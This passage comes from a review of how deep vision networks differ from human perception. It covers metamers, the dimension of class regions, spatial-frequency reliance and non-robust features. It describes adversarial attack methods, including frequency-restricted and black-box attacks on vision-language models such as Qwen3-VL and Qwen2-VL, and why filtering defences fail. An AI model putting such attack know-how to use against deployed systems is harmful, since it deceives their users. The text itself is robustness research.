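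*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that also looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference, but needs no gradients. It tries to keep the response of one unit steady, such as the output unit for "cup", while pushing either the activity at an earlier stage or the pixels themselves as far as possible from their values for the reference image.

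An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. In each round, the algorithm makes 50 pictures and scores them on both goals. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The algorithm bases each new round on the best 30 percent and runs for up to 500 rounds. It needs only the responses to each picture, so neuroscientists could in principle use it on neurons recorded in a living brain.

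Twenty-five people then saw some of the pictures for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those from a standard one, but this advantage shrank when the method changed activity at deeper stages. Pictures from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise, while those from the standard network were most recognisable when the method changed the deepest stage.

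Metamers from the standard network show the opposite trend. Tausani and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to test whether images were recognisable, and found that 12 percent of the standard network's late-stage metamers were, compared with 64 percent of its late-stage Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures. These results are compatible because "late-stage" means different things in the two methods. A late-stage metamer preserves the activity at that stage, while Stretch-and-Squeeze changes that activity as much as possible and preserves only one unit's response.

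The image generator probably matters as well. It learned from natural pictures, so it is biased toward natural-looking results, and its pictures for the standard network lacked the fine noise that such networks often produce. The method also keeps the unit's response only roughly constant. In one experiment the response fell by about a third on average, though it usually remained as strong as the response to the natural images that activate the unit most.

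### Using human answers during the search

The methods so far consult people only after the search has finished. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses people's answers to steer the search. The search starts from a photograph and changes the image along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and people's answers determine how far to go.

In each trial, a participant sees the original and the altered picture in random order, then one of them again, and says which it was. The next change is smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The researchers estimate the size of change at which participants are right about 71 percent of the time and treat it as the boundary of what looks the same. Eight people completed the experiment, with 25 trials for each of 54 combinations of network stage, direction and position in the visual field.

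Changes based on the network's first layer had to be larger than changes based on later layers before people noticed them. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early features fit human vision less well. This is compatible with the finding that people easily recognise early-stage metamers, because the two experiments test different things. The metamer test shows whether people notice differences that a network discards, and early stages discard very little. MAME shows how much people overlook of what the network responds to, so it can reveal human invariances that a network lacks, which the metamer test cannot.

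The resulting map of human vision is still sparse, covering three components at each of three stages. The researchers derived these components from only 1,000 photographs, using statistics that discard where a feature appears in the picture. Other directions could give different boundaries.

### What a fair test has to fix in advance

The starting image can change the result even for very simple models. Broderick and colleagues studied models that average brightness, or the strength of patterns at several scales and orientations, within windows that widen with distance from the centre of gaze. Wider windows discard more detail. The researchers estimated how wide the windows could be, as a fraction of their distance from the centre of gaze, before people noticed a difference.

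For the pattern model, the limit was about 0.07 when people compared a metamer with the original photograph, but 0.25 when they compared two metamers that both started from noise. Starting from other photographs reduced the second figure to 0.11, though only one participant, a member of the research team, made this comparison. As with the leftover 7 in the worked example, some content of the starting image remains in the metamer because the model is insensitive to it. Two metamers that both started from noise can therefore look alike even when neither looks like the photograph.

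A fair comparison between models should therefore settle these choices before anyone sees the results:

- **What people judge.** They might say whether two images look identical or name a category. The number of possible answers and the comparison image also matter.
- **What the search preserves.** This could be a whole stage or a single unit, and the test needs a limit on how much mismatch is acceptable.
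- **Where the search starts and what it favours.** An image generator counts as a preference, even if nobody adds one to the formula.
- **Typical or worst case.** An average over ordinary searches can rank models, but a claim that a model shares human invariances should also survive a hostile search.
- **Who does the judging.** If a perceptual metric stands in for people, the search should not optimise the same metric, and people should check at least some of the hostile images.

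Even with all this fixed, the same search may find bad metamers more easily in one network than in another. None of these methods samples evenly from all the inputs a model treats as the same, so the share of bad metamers they find does not measure how common such inputs are.

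## How much of image space a model assigns to a concept

A metamer search can show that a network labels some noise-like picture "cat", but not how common such pictures are. Suppose a model's concept of "cat" is the set of all images it confidently labels "cat". Adversarial examples then show that this set includes images people would leave out. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far this set differs from the set of images people would label "cat".

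### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that networks confidently label pictures in which people recognize nothing. It produced the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from random pixels, changes some of them at random, and keeps the new picture if the network gives it a higher score for some class than any earlier picture got. On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that the network called a particular digit with 99.99 percent confidence. The algorithm did worse on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59 percent after 20,000 rounds and only 45 classes reached 99 percent. A version that drew regular patterns instead of separate pixels reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 rounds.

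Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier only learns borders between classes. These borders divide all of image space, so the region for "cat" can extend far beyond any cat picture in the training data.

To test whether people really see nothing in these pictures, Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned ones and asked them to guess the network's label. People chose it over a random alternative 74 percent of the time, and they also beat chance on static. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people were mostly guessing from colours and simple shapes. When the wrong answers shared those features, people picked the network's label 28.5 percent of the time, where chance was 25 percent. On newly made static that fooled two ImageNet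 networks, they did no better than chance. At least some of these pictures therefore lie well outside the human concept.

### Measuring the set

Salvatore and colleagues call the region a network assigns to a class its perceptual manifold (PM):

PM = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. The set is too large to list, so they sampled it. Each sample starts as random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Projected gradient steps, like those used in adversarial attacks, then raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class.

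They then estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary. Their main estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix):

d_PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The participation ratio measures how evenly variation is spread across directions, not how large the set is. For images with only three values, variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2²/2 = 2, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 3²/3 = 3, and variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 12²/102, or about 1.4. The third set is larger than the second but has a lower ratio because most of its variation is in one direction.

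The other estimate, called two nearest neighbours (2NN), compares each sample's distance to its closest neighbour with its distance to the second closest. In high dimensions the two distances are almost equal. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only 3.5 percent farther in 20 dimensions and 0.14 percent farther in 500. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method's high values are only lower bounds.

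| Model and image size | PR, model's set | PR, natural images | 2NN, model's set | 2NN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ImageNet ResNet-50 (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

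The low figures for natural images are consistent with earlier work. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) used a different nearest-neighbour method and estimated ImageNet's intrinsic dimension at between 26 and 43.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction allowed ten distinguishable steps, a 10-dimensional set would hold 10^10 images and a 3,060-dimensional set would hold 10^3060.

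CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, has no fixed classes, so an image counted as a match if it scored at least 0.6. This threshold is strict, since real photographs score about 0.3 for a simple caption and white noise about 0.25. The typical photograph of a bedroom therefore falls outside CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom". The images inside the set looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave a set with the same dimension, within statistical error, as the real captions, so the high dimension has little to do with what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. It could reflect how CLIP responds to noise-like patterns in general, or how the search works.

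### Why dimension could make attacks easy

In three-dimensional space, a random point is usually closer to a large flat sheet than to a thin wire, because the sheet extends in more directions. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simple stand-in, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

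(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The image and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, so their average squared difference is 1/6 in each of these directions, and all of it counts towards the distance between the image and the ellipsoid. The second term covers the other d directions, in which the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre. The ellipsoid has an average radius of R in these directions, so only the part of √(d/6) beyond R counts.

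For CIFAR-10 images, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. Simulations of the whole distance gave about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random images are 512 apart on the same scale, so a random image is almost as far from a low-dimensional set as it is from another random image.

This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, and even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much farther away.

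For real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the search moved each noise image before it reached the set. The squared distance was close to zero for standard networks, so their sets lie much closer to the noise images than the ellipsoids do.

### Noise in, noise out

Those short distances make the dimension estimates hard to interpret. If the search barely changes the starting noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, and noise varies equally in every direction. Any set that lies close to all the starting points will then appear to have nearly full dimension, whatever its shape.

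The size of this effect can be calculated. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, that is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and 130,800 for ImageNet images. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for their standard networks, nearly the same as the starting noise would give without any search. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on transformers, describes the same kind of bias, with evenly spread noise pulling the participation ratio up toward the total number of dimensions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples can also distort the ratio, but the CIFAR-10 estimates had levelled off by a million samples.

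Starting the search from different images could give a very different answer. Plain-coloured images differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so a search that began from them and had no random steps would return samples with at most three degrees of freedom, even if the network assigned an enormous set of images to the concept.

A set can come close to every point in image space and still have little volume. A fine mesh of wires can run through a room so that no point is far from a wire, while the wires take up almost none of the space. The ten class probabilities add up to one, so no image can get more than 0.9 for two classes. The ten sets therefore don't overlap, and on average each occupies at most a tenth of image space. Salvatore and colleagues write that a 3,060-dimensional set fills nearly all of image space, which cannot be true of volume for every class.

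*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by two of the same researchers and others, gives better evidence that the high figures are not just leftover noise. Each search started from a training photograph of another class and could move only along d randomly chosen directions. The researchers found the smallest d at which the search usually reached 50 percent confidence in the target class. The reasoning is that two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In a room, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class, which implies sets of more than 3,000 dimensions.

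This avoids the noisy start, but the estimate still depends partly on distance. The method measures how large the set looks from the starting photograph, and a nearby set looks larger than a distant one. Both methods support the weaker claim that a standard network's "cat" region comes very close to almost any image, in a great many directions.

The region also contains pictures that people would accept as examples of the concept. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) searched for images that match a caption according to CLIP. It built each image as a sum of layers, from a single coloured square up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers together. With small random shifts and added noise during the search, this produced recognisable volcanoes and winter streets, while searching over pixels directly produced images that look like noise. The region does include those noise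 images, but how often they turn up depends on the search method.

### What people would accept

The human side of the comparison has the opposite problem, because Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of natural photographs, which are only some of the images people would call a cat. People also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise over it. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, 2017) found that people cope with added noise better than the networks of the time did.

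Even faint noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that, in general, even a thin tube around a low-dimensional set has the same dimension as the whole space. In this strict sense, the human set for "cat" has full dimension too, and so does any network's set that contains at least one image.

The participation ratio mostly ignores faint noise, so this objection alone does not close the gap. If cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, their ratio is 10. Adding noise with 1 percent of the photographs' total variance raises it to 10.2, and adding noise with as much variance as the photographs raises it only to about 40. The 2NN estimate is more sensitive because it depends on distances between close neighbours, where even faint noise can matter.

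But people accept other changes that the participation ratio does count. If one clear picture of a cat fills the left half of the frame and random static fills the right half, people would call the image a cat whatever the static looked like. The participation ratio of the collection of all such images is 1,536. Adding ordinary cat photographs would lower the ratio, even though it would make the collection larger. Neither 10 nor 1,536 is the dimension of the human concept. To measure that dimension, researchers would have to search for images that people accept, as they did for the networks, but people provide no gradient to guide the search.

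The comparison of samples is more convincing than the comparison of dimensions. A standard network confidently labels noise "cat", and people do not.

### Dimension and robustness

If high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found this pattern with both estimates of dimension. Using the participation ratio, they also found it among ImageNet networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images.

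Some samples also became recognisable in more robust networks. In a network with 43 percent robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample shown still looked like noise. In a network with 71 percent, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and people could recognise these animals in the samples shown, but most other classes still gave unrecognisable images. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance.

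Salvatore and colleagues present this as an alternative to explaining adversarial examples by non-robust features. But the link is a correlation, and part of it may come from the fixed confidence threshold of 0.9. Standard networks often assign 95 percent confidence or more to photographs they classify correctly, while robust networks assign 60 to 70 percent, so the typical photograph is inside a standard network's set but outside a robust network's. Dividing a network's output scores by a constant greater than 1 would shrink the set and move it farther from the starting noise, without changing any label or the network's true robustness. A fairer comparison would base each network's threshold on its confidence on real photographs.

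The measured distances also don't explain why robust networks remain vulnerable. For the lowest-dimensional sets, the search moved noise images a squared distance of about 600 and natural images only slightly less. Yet attacks limited to a squared distance of about 3 still fool the most robust networks on many test images. An attack only has to push an image across the nearest class border, whereas the search has to reach 90 percent confidence in a particular class.

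In 2022, Fort and colleagues found the opposite relationship for other kinds of robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and to the 15 types of image damage in a standard test. Dimension was also higher in wider networks and in those trained on more data. Averaging several networks was the exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered dimension. Both studies' results may be right, because random damage differs from a targeted attack and the studies measured dimension differently. But the 2022 results are evidence against treating low dimension as a general sign of a better or more human-like classifier.

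A direct test of the causal claim would shrink the sets of images a network assigns to concepts by some means other than adversarial training, then attack the network. Nguyen and colleagues tried something close to the first step when they retrained networks with an extra class for meaningless pictures, using only the patterned ones. On MNIST, evolution still found new patterns that fooled the network after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the extra class. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which is much easier than learning the limits of people's concepts.

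## Spatial frequencies that networks use and people do not

Networks confidently label many pictures that look like static to people, possibly because they recognise objects partly from fine detail that people barely register. If so, an attacker could change that detail without anybody noticing. To test this, researchers separate a picture's fine detail from its coarse structure.

### Splitting a picture into stripes

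Spatial frequency measures how often brightness alternates across an image. A fence with 20 evenly spaced pickets across the frame has a frequency of 20 cycles per image, where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark one. Gradual shading and broad shapes have low frequencies, while fur and small print have high ones. An image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for ImageNet networks, can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 28 to 56 cycles is one octave and 56 to 112 is the next.

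Every picture is a sum of striped patterns, and a calculation called the Fourier transform finds them. Take a single row of four pixels with brightness values (10, 5, 4, 5):

(10, 5, 4, 5) = 6 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 3 × (1, 0, −1, 0) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

The first pattern is the average brightness, the second has one cycle across the row, and the third has two. A low-pass filter might drop the third pattern, which leaves the smoother row (9, 6, 3, 6). A high-pass filter keeps only the high-frequency patterns.

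Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. Moving the one-cycle pattern a single pixel to the right turns the row into (7, 8, 7, 2), although every amplitude is the same as before. Phase matters a great deal for recognition, because edges appear where the stripes of many frequencies line up. For a whole image of M by N pixels, the transform is

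F(u, v) = Σ_m Σ_n x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

Here x(m, n) is the brightness of one pixel, and u and v count the cycles in the two directions. F(u, v) is a complex number whose size gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase.

### The early case for fine detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, with frequencies up to a chosen limit, and a high-frequency part with everything above it. With the limit at 12 cycles, the low-frequency part looked almost identical to the original, and people could barely see anything in the high-frequency part. Yet a ResNet-18 labeled some images correctly when given the original or the high-frequency part, but incorrectly when given the low-frequency part.

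On such an image, the network cannot be both accurate and robust. If x is the original and x_l its low-frequency part, an attacker allowed a perturbation larger than the distance between them can replace x with x_l, which changes the network's answer but not a person's. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with eight selected images, which don't show how often it happens.

It is also unclear from their work how much the fine detail reveals about the label. With the limit at 12 cycles, networks trained on only the low-frequency part reached 75.2 percent accuracy on ordinary images, while those trained on only the high-frequency part reached 10.0 percent, the same as guessing. But in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the test images as well as the training images, and their ImageNet networks reached more than 50 percent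 accuracy on high-frequency pictures that were almost invisible to people. The choice of test images probably explains much of this difference. Coarse structure is new to a network trained only on fine detail, so the network can misclassify an ordinary photograph even if the useful detail is still there.

Yin and colleagues then added one striped pattern at a time to test images, each at the same overall strength, and recorded the errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. The same trade-off appeared with everyday image damage. Adversarial training raised accuracy on speckled images from 70 to 82 percent but lowered it from 90 to 73 percent on foggy ones, where the damage is mostly low-frequency.

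Yin and colleagues explain that JPEG compression should fail as a defence against adversarial examples because an ordinary network is fragile at almost every frequency. An attacker who knows about the compression can search among the low frequencies. Several teams had proposed the defence because compression discards fine detail, and they had concluded that adversarial examples were a high-frequency problem.

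Wang and colleagues also had limited success when they smoothed the filters in a network's first layer, which makes the network respond less to fine detail. For perturbations of up to 0.03 (roughly 8/255), smoothing raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 0.3 to 8.6 percent but cut accuracy on clean images from 85.6 to 63.1 percent. Adversarial training did better on both measures, with 40.3 percent accuracy under the same attack and 70.7 percent on clean images.

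### The band people use

Wang and colleagues assumed that people see only the low frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people need. They used critical band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise to one range of frequencies at a time. If noise in a range ruins recognition, the observer must have been relying on that range.

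Fourteen people and 76 trained networks sorted the same 1,100 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The photographs were grey and had only 20 percent of their original contrast, which left room for strong noise. The noise came in four strengths and seven bands, each an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50 percent, then converted it to a sensitivity score from 0 to 4. Each extra point means that half as much noise was enough, and 0 means that even the strongest noise was not. Finally, they fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

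score = A · exp(−(b − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here b is the number of octaves above the lowest band, A is the height of the curve, and μ is its centre. The width at half height is 2σ√(2 ln 2) octaves. For people, μ is about 4.5 and σ about 0.425, so the curve is centred near 40 cycles per image and is 1.00 octave wide, spanning roughly 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier studies found a similarly narrow band for reading letters and detecting stripes. A band this narrow is more surprising for photographs, where objects vary so much in size and detail.

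Subramanian and colleagues estimated that the networks' frequency bands were two to four times as wide as the human band, though the full range ran from 2.30 octaves for a transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise above and below the human band therefore harmed networks while leaving people largely unaffected. More adversarial training also made the band wider, and so less like the human one.

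Some of the extra width may come from the scoring. Suppose a person's scores in the seven bands are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, which makes a curve two octaves wide at half height. A network that tolerates only a quarter as much noise at every frequency could score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which makes a curve four octaves wide, even though its relative preference among frequencies is the same. The finding that some noise harms networks and not people would still hold, but the width of the band would partly measure how easily noise disturbs the network overall.

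A difference in contrast may also help reconcile this result with that of Yin and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high frequencies. They used images with ordinary contrast, while every image in the masking test had low contrast. They also found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on low-contrast images, so an adversarially trained network may start the masking test closer to the 50 percent line, and less noise in any band would push it below.

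### Shape and texture

Fine detail carries much of an object's texture, so a preference for certain frequencies could be related to the well-known tendency of networks to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. In the best-known one, a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 ranked "Indian elephant" first, with 63.9 percent confidence. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when trained on a version of ImageNet with altered styles, so its design does not force it to prefer texture.

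Shape bias is the share of these conflicting pictures that an observer classifies by shape. Subramanian and colleagues use a figure of 0.99 for people, while most of their networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Networks with narrower bands tended to have stronger shape bias. Band width alone accounted for 29 percent of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51 percent.

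For robustness, the relationship was reversed. Among adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands withstood attacks better, and the same three measurements accounted for 66 percent of the variation in robust accuracy. But there were only ten networks, all versions of one ResNet-50 with different levels of adversarial training, including zero. With so few, three measurements unrelated to robustness would account for about a third of the variation on average.

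Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing a network's band to match people's might make the network more robust. Their correlation gives little reason to expect this, and they acknowledge that they did not test for cause and effect.

### Steering networks towards the human band

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shift in the spatial frequencies that networks rely on explained why the networks had become more robust after training to match recordings of human brain activity.

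To measure which frequencies a network relies on, the researchers attacked it and split the successful perturbations into frequency bands one octave wide. An attack with a limited perturbation size should concentrate on the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The researchers compared ten networks, seven matched to different brain regions and three controls, with an ordinary one. The table gives the rank correlation between the change in each band's share of the perturbation and the gain in robustness. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the networks by either measure gives the same order.

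| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 looks like strong support for the human band. To find out whether it was causal, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and steered them towards chosen frequencies without using any brain data. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they kept one band intact and scrambled the phase of the rest:

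φ′ = angle of [M e^(iφ) + (1 − M) e^(iφ_r)]

Here φ is the original phase of a striped pattern and φ_r is a random one. M is 1 inside the chosen band, which leaves the phase unchanged, and falls to 0 outside it, which makes the phase random. As in the four-pixel example, every pattern keeps its amplitude, but the stripes outside the band move to random positions. Only the edges and outlines in the intact band remain, so the network has to learn from them. The test images were ordinary photographs.

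Steering shifted perturbations against the new networks towards the intended band. But networks steered to the human band were less robust than unsteered ones, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Steering to low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it modestly. Networks steered to both the human band and the frequencies below 3.5 cycles were also less robust than unsteered ones.

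Shao and colleagues also did the reverse, scrambling only one band at a time. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The human band therefore contributes to robustness but is not uniquely important.

Networks steered to rely on the human band did not become robust, so relying on that band is not enough, and something else must make the brain-matched networks robust. Low frequencies may explain a small part of their robustness, but steering moved networks much further towards low frequencies than brain matching did and improved robustness less. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. Steering did little to produce such representations, perhaps because it affects where a network finds information but not which information it extracts.

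They inferred reliance from adversarial perturbations, which is another reason for caution about the 0.98. Anything that changes how a network can be attacked may also change the measure, even if the network still uses the same frequencies to recognise objects.

The experiment leaves one version of the hypothesis open. Shao and colleagues raised the human band's share of the perturbation, but they did not repeat the masking test, so nobody knows whether any of their networks had a band as narrow as a person's. They also changed the networks' frequency preferences only through the training images. Building a preference into the network's design might work better, although a fixed filter can inflate robustness scores by causing gradient masking.

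### Different networks, different weak bands

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and design. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with transformers in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They altered images with standard attacks, then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images and gradually put them back.

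When images contained only their lowest spatial frequencies, convolutional networks classified attacked images about as accurately as clean ones. As higher frequencies were added back, accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to around 40 percent and then fell to zero, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. For transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and most of the damage came from the low and middle frequencies.

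Chen and colleagues suggest defending convolutional networks by filtering out the harmful frequencies. But they tested this with attacks that did not take the filter into account, the same weakness Yin and colleagues had pointed out in JPEG defences. The experiment shows which frequencies ordinary attacks use to fool the network, but an attacker using only other frequencies might still succeed.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, was vulnerable to attacks restricted to either low or high spatial frequencies. After each step of projected gradient descent, they removed any part of the perturbation outside the permitted band. On 400 questions, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks succeeded 79.0 percent of the time using only low frequencies, 82.25 percent using only high frequencies, and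 81.25 percent with no frequency restriction.

High frequencies are still more useful to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, left low frequencies alone because changes there were visible. Without access to the model's internals, they tried random changes to the high frequencies and kept whichever moved the model's answer furthest. The share of real CIFAR-10 photographs that Qwen2-VL-7B judged to be real fell from 89 to 72 percent. On larger photographs from the COCO collection, it fell only from 91.6 to 91.0 percent, so this crude search is much weaker than an attack that uses gradients.

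*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), adapts a human vision test to eight models, showing them faint noise patterns at different frequencies and asking whether a pattern is present. The correlation between the models' sensitivity curves and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched people in both the shape of the curve and overall sensitivity. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. In the two models examined further, added noise reduced accuracy most at the frequencies the model detected best. If this holds more widely, making a network rely on a different frequency band would mostly shift its vulnerability to noise to that band.

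### How much frequency explains

Spatial frequency explains some differences between people and networks quite well. Networks can use detail that people hardly see, and attackers can hide changes in that detail. Frequency also helps predict which kinds of image corruption adversarial training will help with. It explains much less about why small targeted changes fool networks at all.

An attacker limited to a single octave of spatial frequency can still change an image in many ways. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and about 22,000 of them describe the patterns between 28 and 56 cycles per image. That is seven times as many as in an entire CIFAR-10 image, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool. Only about 110 numbers describe the patterns below 3.5 cycles per image, which might be part of why relying on very low frequencies helps a little.

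The other reason is that changes with the same frequencies can have very different effects. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog in its average strength at every frequency. The network's accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent, though this training should have prepared it for fog if frequency were what mattered.

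## Predictive patterns in data that people cannot see

Yin and colleagues' networks correctly labelled more than half of a set of filtered pictures that looked almost blank to people, so images can contain evidence about the label that people miss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such evidence explains many adversarial examples. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image, which changes the model's answer without changing what people see.

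### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

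It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose two features both equal +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and an attacker can shift the first by at most 0.3 and the second by up to 1.5. The first feature is robust because its worst-case agreement with the label is 0.7. The second has a worst-case agreement of −0.5, so the attacker can make it indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training treats the two features as equally good because they predict the label equally well on unaltered images.

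### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a network that never encounters them in training should be more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. On CIFAR-10, they did the following:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 and record its activations g at the last layer before the class scores.
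2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖, where x_r is the image under construction.
4. Give the finished image the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the finished images in the ordinary way, then test it on the original test set.

Steps 2 and 3 are a search for model metamers that starts from a photograph. Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the starting image, which is unrelated to the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

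| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

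Attack size here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by just over 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

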